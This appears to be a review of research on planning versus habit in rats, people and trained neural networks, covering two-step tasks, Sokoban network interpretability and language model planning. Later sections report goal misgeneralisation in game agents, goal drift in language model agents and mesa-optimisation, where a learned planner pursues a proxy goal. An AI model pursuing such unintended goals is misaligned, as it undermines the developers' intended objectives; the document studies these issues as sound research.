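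A rat's strategy may also vary over time. In *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, Venditto, Miller and colleagues reanalysed the rats' choices with a model that lets each strategy's influence change. If a rat's strategy does vary, a single average weight could hide periods when the rat relied more on another strategy.

Hasz and Redish (2018) point out in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* that experience usually makes behaviour more automatic, but that most of the evidence comes from tasks with a single, simple choice. Their own two-step task had a different weakness, because the rats may have confused end states that shared a location.

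### Rules that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues argue that an animal with enough training could learn simple rules that produce the same choices as planning. Suppose choice port A usually leads to the left-hand water port and choice port B to the right-hand one. A rat could learn four responses:

| What happened on the last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Water on the left | A |
| No water on the left | B |
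| Water on the right | B |
| No water on the right | A |

If a rat chose B, unexpectedly went left and found water, it would then switch to A, as a planner would. But the last outcome would trigger the switch, much as a tone might trigger a lever press, without the rat predicting where A leads.

This rule uses only the last trial, so researchers can detect it by checking whether earlier trials also affect choices. The influence of past trials fades gradually in a planner. Economides and colleagues found that events up to three trials back influenced people's choices as expected from planning, so this rule alone cannot explain their results.

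A more sophisticated rule is harder to detect. The animal learns that the task has two hidden states, one in which the left water port is better and one in which the right is. It uses recent outcomes to estimate which state it is in, then chooses A for the first state and B for the second. If it starts out undecided and finds water on the left, the probability that the left is better rises to 80%. A second success there raises it to about 94%. One failure then lowers it to only about 74%, so the animal still chooses A. (This example assumes a 2% chance that the water ports swap between trials.)

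In simulations by Akam and colleagues, an agent with this rule earned about as much reward as a planner, and the influence of past trials faded in much the same way. They suggest that animals would learn such a rule only after long training, because the pattern takes many swaps to become clear. They also suggest that it might explain why the people who were distracted could apparently still plan. Those people had completed roughly 900 to 1,150 trials by the end of day 3, compared with about 200 in a typical study.

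Making planning more rewarding can create a further problem. When Akam and colleagues simulated a task with the same probabilities as the rats', the planner was rewarded on 65% of trials and an agent using ordinary cached values on 59%. But in this task, a simple comparison of successive trials made the second agent look like a planner. When this agent strongly preferred one action, that action was usually correct, and correct choices more often lead to rewarded common transitions. The agent therefore repeated its choice after these transitions partly because it already preferred that action. Accounting for whether each choice was correct removed the false sign of planning, but it does not exclude the possibility that choices follow a rule based on hidden states.

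Researchers can compare how well a planner and a hidden-state rule fit an animal's choices. This worked in the simulations, but each agent had 100,000 trials and the differences were small. Brain recordings might help if they showed the animal representing the place it was about to reach. Silencing the hippocampus is less informative, because that region might also help a rat keep track of the hidden state.

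The best solution is probably to change which choice leads where. If A starts leading mainly to the right, a rat that has learned the new transitions should choose B to reach water on the left. A rat that still follows the old rule will choose A and usually end up on the wrong side. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task with such reversals. An animal could learn a rule for this task too, but the rule would have to combine where the water is with where each choice leads. Miller and colleagues kept the transitions fixed for each rat, so their rats could have used the simpler rule.

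### Repeated responses and varied problems

Economides and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their result with the overtraining experiments. An overtrained rat repeats one action for one outcome, but their participants practised using a stable set of transitions while the best choice kept changing. Repetition might therefore favour habits, whereas practice on varied problems with the same structure might make planning easier and deeper.

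| Experiment | What stayed the same | What varied | Result of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1982 | The lever and its food | Nothing important | Devaluation no longer reduced pressing |
| Economides and colleagues | Where each choice usually led | The chance of a coin | Distraction interfered less with apparent planning |
| van Opheusden and colleagues | The rules of the game | The position on the board | Deeper search and fewer oversights |
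| Ariani and colleagues | Which finger each digit stood for | The order of the digits | Preparation further ahead |
| Miller and colleagues | Where each choice usually led | Which port gave more water | Apparent planning after long training |

The pattern fits, but these experiments also differ in species, task and measure. None of the four experiments that suggest better or lasting planning tested whether devaluing an outcome changed the practised behaviour.

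In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety more directly. Each trial began with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple planet. Each planet gave out points, and the number slowly changed. Someone who learns that the red planet now gives more points can plan to go there from either pair. Someone who relies on cached values will favour the ship they just took there, but their choice in the other pair won't change.

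For the first 125 trials, 69 people usually saw the same pair as on the previous trial, while 71 usually saw the other pair. Both groups saw each pair equally often. They then did another 125 trials in which the pair stayed the same half the time. In these later trials, the group that had seen more alternation relied more on planning (*d* = 0.4, a small to moderate effect, with a one-sided test). Because the later trials were the same for both groups, the difference probably reflects what they had learned in the first 125.

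This supports the first part of the proposed explanation, that the kind of practice matters as well as the amount. It does not show that variety made planning deeper or less demanding, because the task needed only one step of planning. Held and colleagues measured planning only in the test phase, so the difference could mean that alternation increased planning or that repetition reduced it. People could also have learned to treat the two ships bound for the same planet as interchangeable, which would let them apply what they learned from a reward in one pair to another pair without planning each time.

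Repetition does not always produce habits. Thrailkill and colleagues showed in rats that uncertainty about a reward can keep an action goal-directed even when the action itself stays the same.

Variety does not guarantee planning either, because a person or animal can memorise a response for each situation if there are few enough. Akam and colleagues give the example of someone travelling from home to work, who may have many possible routes but, with experience, may need to know only whether it is rush hour to choose one that works. The rats' task has only two hidden states, so a rat could solve it in the same way. Four-in-a-row has far too many positions to memorise, so the increase in planning depth is harder to explain by learned responses, although players may still recognise recurring patterns.

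## Planning and habit in trained neural networks

Researchers can distinguish planning from pattern recognition more easily in artificial neural networks than in people, because they can read a network's internal activity, alter it precisely, and save copies of the network throughout training.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. In most of the experiments below, the training was model-free, meaning that rewards changed the weights and nobody gave the network a model of its surroundings or a procedure for searching ahead. The term describes only the training, so the network may still have learned a model and a way to plan with it, just as a rat rewarded for pressing a lever may learn what pressing produces.

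### Fast learning with fixed weights

In 2018, Wang and others trained a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, on many rounds of a two-step task. They then tested it with its weights fixed. Its choices still changed from trial to trial because its activity retained traces of recent events, and the choices followed the pattern expected from a planner. Slow model-free training had apparently produced a second, faster way of learning that took account of where each choice usually led.

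Mice may also learn at two speeds. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* describes mice and networks that practised a task in which the better choice kept switching. The mice got better at adjusting over many sessions, which required changes in the connections between cells in the orbitofrontal cortex. Expert mice, however, could adjust from trial to trial without such changes. The result supports two speeds of learning, but it is not evidence that the faster one involves planning, because the task did not require any.

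Wang and others' network might also have learned one of the rules described in the previous section, which imitate planning. Such rules are less likely to work on harder problems.

### A puzzle network that benefits from extra time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. There are far too many levels for a network to memorise a response for each position.

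The best network had no built-in search. It used standard components and ran the same computation three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large network without this repetition and 84% for one designed to simulate future moves.

Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning in the network's behaviour and found all of them: handling new layouts, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time. The network solved considerably more levels when they made it process the starting board several times before its first move.

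This suggests planning, but extra computation could also improve a complicated rule for recognising good moves. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers had to look directly for plans.

### Reading plans out of the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design for 250 million moves. Its internal activity forms a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The researchers reasoned that if the network plans, it should be possible to predict from a square's numbers what will happen there later.

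For every square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never.

To read the answers, they used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. For each answer *k*, a probe calculates

score<sub>*k*</sub> = *w*<sub>*k*</sub> · *g*,

where *g* is the list of 32 numbers for the square and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is a list of 32 weights that the probe has learned. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. A probe has only 160 weights in total, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself.

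Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 attempts at levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with misses and false alarms. The table gives the average over the five answers, so a probe cannot score well by always predicting "never".

| What the probe received | Player's next step | Next push of a box |
|---|---|---|
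| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the network's final layer | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the final layer | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The 3 × 3 probes give the fairer comparison, because a single square of the board contains almost no information about what will happen there. Even with these probes, the network's activity predicted future moves much better than the board did.

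Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the early routes took two boxes to the same target, and the network then redirected one of them. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, its plans became better predictions of its later actions.

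They also built levels with a trap. A box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earned an immediate reward but sealed the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but had to wait three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. A search that works backwards from the end of the corridor should show this pattern, since a longer corridor takes longer to search.

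### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network does not use. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plans and watched what happened. To make a square represent answer *k*, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the network's activity there:

new *g* = *g* + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>.

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which one box could. The network normally chose the short route. They marked the squares of that route as "never" and added the direction that began the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

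| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The changes could also improve the network's play. In another 200 levels with corridor traps, the network failed every time unless it could wait. Adding the right step to its plan let it solve levels without waiting. This is hard to explain if the decoded routes were only a by-product of choosing each move.

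However, those levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried a similar method on a standard set of hard levels. Their probes predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed its actual direction in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. Once the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. The plans clearly affect behaviour, but they are harder to override in difficult levels.

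### Planning as training continues

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The representations of future moves mostly appeared early in this period. Copies with clearer representations also gained more from waiting, so the plans and the benefit of extra time developed together. The fully trained network represented its plans slightly better than the copy at 50 million moves.

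Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit of waiting over a longer period of training by comparing how many levels the network solved with eight extra steps of waiting and with none. The benefit appeared within 70 million training steps. With further training, it grew on hard levels but shrank on levels of medium difficulty.

The decline on medium levels resembles a change from planning to habit, but it has other possible explanations. The network may have learned to finish its plans for these levels in the time it normally had. It may also have become better at giving itself extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the trained network often moved in circles before an irreversible push, and that its plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they trained a network with a lower penalty for standing still, it circled less and stood still more but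 spent the same total time on the two, so the circling was probably a way to gain time.

Training on Sokoban therefore produced planning, and there is no sign that longer training removed it. This fits the proposal in the previous section that varied problems favour planning, since Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 900,000 different levels. A good test would be to train an identical network for just as long on a handful of levels, then change the levels slightly. Guez and colleagues trained networks on smaller sets of levels, and the networks still performed well on new ones, but the aim was to measure how efficiently they learned, not to produce habits.

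### How the network builds a plan

Bush and colleagues describe the network's method as a search that evaluates plans and revises bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious in 2024. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and choosing the best. They could not find a representation of how good each plan was, or of several complete plans at once. The amount of time that helped the network most also did not match the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan using rules of thumb.

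Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The three layers each store 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. Of the 96 channels, 59 store future movements. In one of these, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

Building a plan then takes several stages:

1. The network marks the first steps away from each box and the last steps towards each target.
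2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these marks. A box pushed right from one square arrives at the next square to the right, so the mark spreads there.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then take its place.
4. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The second stage contains part of a model of the puzzle, since it represents where each push leads. To test how much the movement channels matter, the researchers erased the information these channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The larger number of movement channels does not explain the difference, because erasing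 a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

The researchers also multiplied the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could then solve a 40 × 40 level. Four other networks trained from different random starting weights contained similar channels and connections.

So the network learned part of what leads to what and uses it to construct a route before acting, which is more than storing a response to each board. This is not quite model-based learning in the usual sense, because nobody has shown that the network calculates and compares the values of different plans.

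Evidence from other networks is less detailed. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban-playing network of a different design and in a network that played a small version of Pac-Man. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks, trained without a model in an open-ended environment, returned to earlier food patches and explored where they were uncertain. It describes this as planning-like behaviour, but behaviour alone cannot rule out that the return visits came from a good memory for places.

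### Changed walls and moved rewards

Bush and colleagues also changed the layout during a level. In the examples they show, adding a wall across the planned route led the network to form a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan sometimes switched to the shortcut and sometimes stayed the same. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

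These cases resemble transition revaluation, but the test is easier because the network could see the new layout on the board, whereas people in the picture task had to rely on memory. The results are also individual examples rather than success rates.

None of these experiments devalued an outcome, and the usual devaluation test would not work on such a network. Taufeeque and colleagues rewarded theirs with 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing a level, but the network's input is only a picture of the board. If an experimenter fixed the weights and then made the boxes worth −1 point each, the input would not change, so the network's behaviour would not change either. If training continued under the new rewards, the network could learn about them from experience.

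The Sokoban network therefore has something like the belief required for goal-directed action, since it plans flexibly and its plans reflect what its moves do. But its goal seems to be fixed by training, and it has no way to adjust to the current value of the outcome. It even forms routes between boxes and targets on boards that have no player, where it cannot move anything.

In 2022, Langosco and others trained agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level, so the goal could have been either to get the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents still avoided obstacles in levels they had never seen, so they had not simply memorised a series of movements.

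After the coin was moved, the agents kept doing what had earned the reward, even though it no longer worked. This could be a habit of running right, but it could equally be a plan to reach the wrong place, the end of the level, because reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward. Moving the coin does not distinguish the two. Blocking the usual way to the end might, if the level offered a detour that began by going left.

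Language model agents can show a related problem without any further training. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, had agents manage simulated share portfolios and switched their goal partway through, for example between high profits and low emissions. At the end, some agents stated a goal that differed from their current assigned one. When the goal switch was the only manipulation, these agents almost always stated a mixture of the two goals, and only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal outright. The agents' actions generally matched their stated goals. Because both goals came from instructions rather than repeated reward, this is evidence that old instructions can continue to influence agents, not that training had produced a habit.

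### Turning search into fast responses

Training can also make search less necessary. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches ahead during its training games, and its network learns to predict the moves that the search favours. With practice, the network can suggest a good move without searching, which resembles the traditional account of habit formation. The full program still searches when it plays, so it combines fast responses with planning, much as "plan-until-habit" does.

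Guez and colleagues ask whether a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. It should if planning means only choosing well in new situations. But if planning means working out consequences at the time of choice, the answer depends on what happens inside the network, and two networks that make the same moves could differ in whether they plan.

A single network can also learn both kinds of control. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* trained a network with two pathways on a version of the two-step task in which a signal sometimes indicated that the transitions had reversed. One pathway learned a default policy under pressure to keep it simple, and the other could depart from that policy to earn more reward. According to *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, a review of such work,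 the default pathway's choices resembled those of an agent with cached values, while the other's resembled a planner's.

This supports the idea that habits are a form of compression. But the researchers built the two pathways and pushed only one of them toward simplicity, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would divide a network this way.

### Devaluation and two-step tests on language models

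Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model can read that an outcome has lost its value, so researchers can give it a devaluation test. No one appears to have run such a test directly. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose one but do not carry it out.

In their design, a language model agent earns rewards for giving certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. The agent then takes an extinction test. The aim is to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour:

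| If the agent keeps responding because of | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of what each response earns | Silencing the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong habits | Insensitivity to devaluation appears only after long training | Intact | Restores sensitivity |
| Weak goal-directed control | Insensitivity is similar after short and long training | Impaired | Does not restore sensitivity |

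Unlike a rat, a language model has read descriptions of habits, so it may keep responding after long training because that is what they describe. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a control copy of the model, which reads an account of the training but does not undergo it. If this copy behaves the same way, reading alone could explain the result. They consider the silencing test the most informative because it changes the network and leaves the text the same. But the test works only if researchers can find separate parts of the model for habits and goal-directed control, and such parts may not exist.

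Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3, an early language model, showed signs of planning in a text version of a two-step choice task. This is weak evidence about the effect of reward training, because the study did not compare copies of the model that had received different amounts of it. The model's training text may also have included descriptions of the task.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a different objection, about Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, including two-step tasks. The paper argues that an agent needs three things to perform the two-step task: gradual learning from feedback, a way to evaluate first choices from the transitions, and a memory that links the first choice to the outcome. Predicting people's choices does not show that a model has these. The objection is fair, but the list is probably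 too strict, because an agent that follows Akam and colleagues' hidden-state rule can do the task without evaluating first choices from the transitions.

### Written reasoning and planning inside the network

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes some planning visible. But a model may also plan internally without writing anything, or write text that contributes little to its answer, so written reasoning and internal planning need separate tests.

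*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses when reward training will encourage reasoning. It treats a thought as an action that changes the agent's internal state but not the environment. A thought brings no reward itself, so training reinforces it only if it leads to a better action. This requires the agent to already have useful behaviour that the thought can trigger.

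The same kind of reward could lengthen reasoning or shorten it. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each thought delays the answer by one step, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

| Situation | Correct without thinking | Correct after one thought | Value of answering at once | Value of thinking first | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thought triggers a useful skill | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.72 | Thinking |
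| There is no skill to trigger | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | Answering at once |
| Practice has improved direct answers | 75% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.72 | Answering at once |

In the last row, as in Keramati and colleagues' explanation of habits, further thought is no longer worth the delay.

In 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, wrote longer reasoning as training continued. Length is a crude measure of planning, however, because text can grow longer through repetition and can become shorter when the model does more of the reasoning internally. Bush and colleagues compare the self-correction in the related model R1 with the revised plans in their Sokoban network.

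There is some evidence of internal planning too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked for it in language models that wrote no reasoning. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first choose "an" rather than "a". In successful cases, the researchers often found activity that represented the planned word, and this activity then activated other parts of the network that prepared the words leading up to it.

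Larger models planned more, and models learned common planning tasks faster than rare ones, so frequent practice seems to have encouraged planning in this study. However, the models did not use one mechanism for every task, and their abilities were piecemeal, which suggests that they learned separate solutions rather than a general ability to plan. The study covered only one family of models, and it compared models of different sizes rather than following one model through longer training.

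*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to study both kinds of planning together. The researchers place an agent in a grid and change the layout without making the task harder, to see whether its behaviour stays consistent. They also use probes to look for information about the goal in the network's activity before and after the agent writes its reasoning. Information present beforehand cannot have come from the written text. They test ability separately, since an agent may fail to reach a goal only because it cannot find the way.

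## How far the animal evidence applies to training AI systems

The overtraining experiments suggest a simple argument about AI:

1. Extended reward training moves animals from planning to habit.
2. AI systems undergo extended reward training.
3. Training pressure therefore moves AI systems towards fixed responses.

Long training does not always produce habits. It made Adams's rats insensitive to devaluation, but not those of Thrailkill and colleagues, and in most experiments on people it made no detectable difference. Much AI training also differs from these experiments because it uses no reward. A language model first learns to predict text, and any reward training comes later.

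Even if the premises are qualified with "often", the conclusion follows only if the causes of habits in animals are also present when a network trains.

### Changing control and acquiring planning

A rat starts the experiment already able to learn what an action produces and to link a situation to a response. Overtraining changes which of these two abilities controls its lever pressing. An untrained network has neither ability, so the rat experiments cannot show which one it will learn.

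This objection is weaker for a network that has already learned to plan. Some language models prepare a few words ahead, as described in the previous section. If a developer trains such a model with rewards on one narrow task for a long time, its situation is closer to the rat's. The effect could even be stronger in the network, because further training may change the same weights that made planning possible, and the ability could disappear. Overtrained rats still know what pressing produces, and they can start using that knowledge again after a surprise.

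Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, expect networks to develop in the opposite order to the rats. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* suggests that an AI would learn reflexes first and a planning module later. The planner would at first be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the reflexes would control behaviour until the planner improved. Until then, the AI might show weakness of will, with its planner selecting one action while its reflexes produced another. The essay presents this as a guess based on human willpower and theories of learned planning, and cites no overtraining experiments.

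*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes the stages in more detail, using a hypothetical network that learns a platform game. The network begins with reactions, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If jump height varies between levels, it learns to test the height and adjust. Then its abilities start to combine, so that a jump may also fire a shot that breaks a vase. There are now too many combinations to memorise, and the network needs an internal measure of success to work out how to adapt. Because experiments can be fatal, it learns to simulate them first, and eventually it simulates its own surroundings to choose what to do. Training then gives more influence to whichever part is more useful. According to the essay, "Planning wins" because a planner leads the network into unfamiliar situations where its reactions fail.

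The essay describes itself as highly speculative and its details as probably wrong. The last step in its account also requires an environment that keeps providing something new, which a rat's chamber does not. The account could therefore be right about neural networks without contradicting the overtraining results.

### Learning within a lifetime and across generations

The argument from overtraining compares AI training to a few weeks in the life of one animal. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed, also concerns learning within a lifetime. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment, describes the theory as focusing on what such learning in humans has in common with AI training.

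*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, summarises the theory's account of human values. In this account, when someone sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. This creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts.

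The account resembles Thorndike's law of effect, except that reward strengthens thoughts as well as movements. If planning led to the reward, the reward could strengthen the tendency to plan, so the account doesn't imply that long reward training ends in fixed responses.

AI training can also be compared to evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction over many generations and produced animals that plan. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use this comparison to introduce the idea that training may produce a network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call this mesa-optimisation. In their comparison, evolution corresponds to the training process and the human brain to the network. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement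 Learning* similarly treats evolution and individual learning as nested levels of optimisation.

Evolution is good evidence that a process which selects only for results can produce planning, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens. Hubinger and colleagues note that most organisms, such as plants, rely on built-in rules, and they describe evolution as only an analogy and, to some extent, a proof that this is possible.

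Another difference is that evolution shapes the brain indirectly, by changing DNA, whereas AI training usually adjusts each weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that having to describe a brain compactly in DNA may have favoured general methods such as search. If so, evolution may have been more likely than ordinary network training to produce planning.

### Environments in which planning pays

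Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, used simulations to study when planning helps an animal survive. A prey animal had to cross a 15 × 15 grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. The predator was about 1.5 times as fast as the prey, and it chased the prey 75% of the time and otherwise moved at random.

One version of the prey planned every move, using an accurate map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior. It simulated up to 5,000 future states before each step, which let it look about six moves ahead, although the shortest route to safety took 14. The other version acted from habit by replaying complete routes that had brought the planning prey to safety. It preferred routes that had earned more reward but could not change course once it set off.

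In the first set of simulations, the grid was empty, like open water, and the planning prey could see between one and five squares ahead. In the second, obstacles blocked movement and sight, but nothing else limited how far the prey could see. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by its entropy, which the table shows as the approximate share of squares blocked.

| Environment | Squares blocked | Did planning improve survival over habit? |
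|---|---|---|
| Open water, at every visual range | None | No significant difference |
| Low clutter | Up to 5% | No significant difference |
| Medium clutter | 8–15% | Yes |
| High clutter | 19–32% | No significant difference |

In open water, the successful routes mostly followed the edges, so replaying them worked about as well as planning. With medium clutter, the prey had several ways to escape, and the best one depended on what the predator did. The planning prey hid behind obstacles and changed direction to mislead the predator. When Mugan and MacIver limited the planning prey's vision in these environments, it did no better than habitual prey that could see farther.

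A hybrid version of the prey followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when entering or crossing well-connected parts. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that planned all the time.

Mugan and MacIver compared their grids with natural habitats and found that planning helped most in the grids that resembled savanna, with open and closed areas close together. They suggest that planning became more useful when vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see about 100 times as far. *A short natural history of mental time travels* takes up this idea and points out that most things a fish can see are already within striking range.

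These simulations don't include evolution, so they show where planning would be useful, not whether natural selection would produce it there. The habitual prey is also weaker than many learners that have no model of their environment. A grid of 225 squares allows about 50,000 combinations of prey and predator positions, and a network could learn a response to each, which would let it react to a visible predator without planning. Mugan and MacIver used fixed routes so that the two kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge, but this probably exaggerates the advantage of planning over a well-trained set of responses.

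Their account is also consistent with the overtraining results. They expect an animal to plan when it enters a new territory and to form habits if the threats and food there stay in the same places. Evolution could therefore have produced planners that switch to habits whenever a problem becomes predictable.

### The cost of computation

In Keramati and colleagues' theory, planning takes time, so an animal plans only when the expected benefit exceeds the reward it could otherwise earn in that time. Many networks perform the same amount of computation for every choice, whether or not they use it to plan. Planning adds no delay for these networks, so any expected benefit makes it worthwhile, and the theory's main reason for forming habits doesn't apply.

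There may still be other reasons for an AI system to rely on stored responses. In Daw and colleagues' theory, cached values take control because they eventually become more accurate than an imperfect planner. AI systems often train on enormous amounts of data, which could favour stored responses even if planning took no extra time or computation, as long as the task stays the same. A network also has a limited number of units, and those it uses for planning are unavailable for other purposes. A fixed amount of computation may also be too little for a deep search.

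Training can also penalise a system for taking time. The Sokoban networks in the previous section lost a little reward for every move, and a developer could similarly penalise a language model for long reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to discourage learned search, because training would do more of the work in advance and store the results as rules of thumb.

They expect a penalty on the length of the program to have the opposite effect. Suppose a program that can solve any maze takes 300 bits to describe, while a list of left and right turns takes one bit per turn. The list is shorter for a maze with 100 turns, but the program is shorter for one with 1,000, so the penalty could favour a general maze solver even if the network is trained on only one maze.

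This need not conflict with the theories that explain habits as a form of compression, because the two penalties apply to different things. Piray and Daw's model penalises the agent for departing from its usual choices, which favours habits. Hubinger and colleagues' argument concerns a penalty on storing a long set of instructions, which can favour search. We therefore can't predict from "simplicity" alone whether a network will learn habits or search.

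A penalty on time may also change the goal of any planner that develops. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it takes less computation to pursue something that usually accompanies reward than to work out what leads to the reward itself. People evolved a desire for food and an aversion to pain, so a child doesn't have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chance of having descendants. In a network, pressure to save computation could produce flexible planning towards a goal that matches the intended one only in training. An agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red objects.

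### Narrow and varied training

Animals usually form habits on tasks with one or two actions and predictable outcomes. Large AI models train on a huge variety of problems, and Hubinger and colleagues give a simple mathematical argument that this variety might favour search.

Suppose an environment contains *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can apply a total of *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. It can spend these bits tuning a response to each situation, or use some of them to build a network that does *x* bits of optimisation whenever it faces a situation. If building such a network costs *f*(*x*) bits, the total applied to each situation is

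(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Tuning must be shared among all the situations, but the network can apply its full search to each one. The table shows the best choice of *x* for an invented example with *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = 10*x*².

| Number of situations | Best amount of search, *x* | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1,000.03 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
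| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With one situation, search adds almost nothing. With 200, the best strategy is to spend everything on building the searcher.

This matches the broad pattern in the animal and human results, including Held and colleagues' finding that people planned more after alternating between two problems. But Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Real problems share a lot, and a rule of thumb learned on one may work on thousands of others, so variety may discourage fixed responses less than the formula implies.

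Training can also be varied overall but repetitive in places. A language model trained on many subjects may still receive the same kind of request very often, or finish its training on a narrow task. It could develop fixed responses in those cases while still planning in others.

### Influences with no counterpart in the rat experiments

Hubinger and colleagues list several other features that could make learned search more or less likely. The animal experiments are relevant to only some of them.

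| Feature of training | Expected effect on search | Related evidence from animals or people |
|---|---|---|
| Varied problems | More | Alternating between problems increased later planning |
| Narrow, restricted tasks | Less | Predictable reward promoted habits in rats |
| Penalty on computing time | Less | Hurried people planned fewer steps ahead |
| Pressure for a short program | More | No direct test |
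| Larger networks, and memory that carries over between steps | More | No direct test |
| Need to predict human behaviour | More | None |
| Search already built into the system | Less | None |
| No gradual route to a working planner | Less | None, since the animals could already plan |

Unlike a rat pressing a lever, a language model learns to predict human behaviour, and this may be especially important to how it makes choices. People often plan, so a model that predicts what they will write may need to represent planning, and could reuse the same machinery for its own choices. Predicting people could also make those choices more habitual, because people describe and display habits too.

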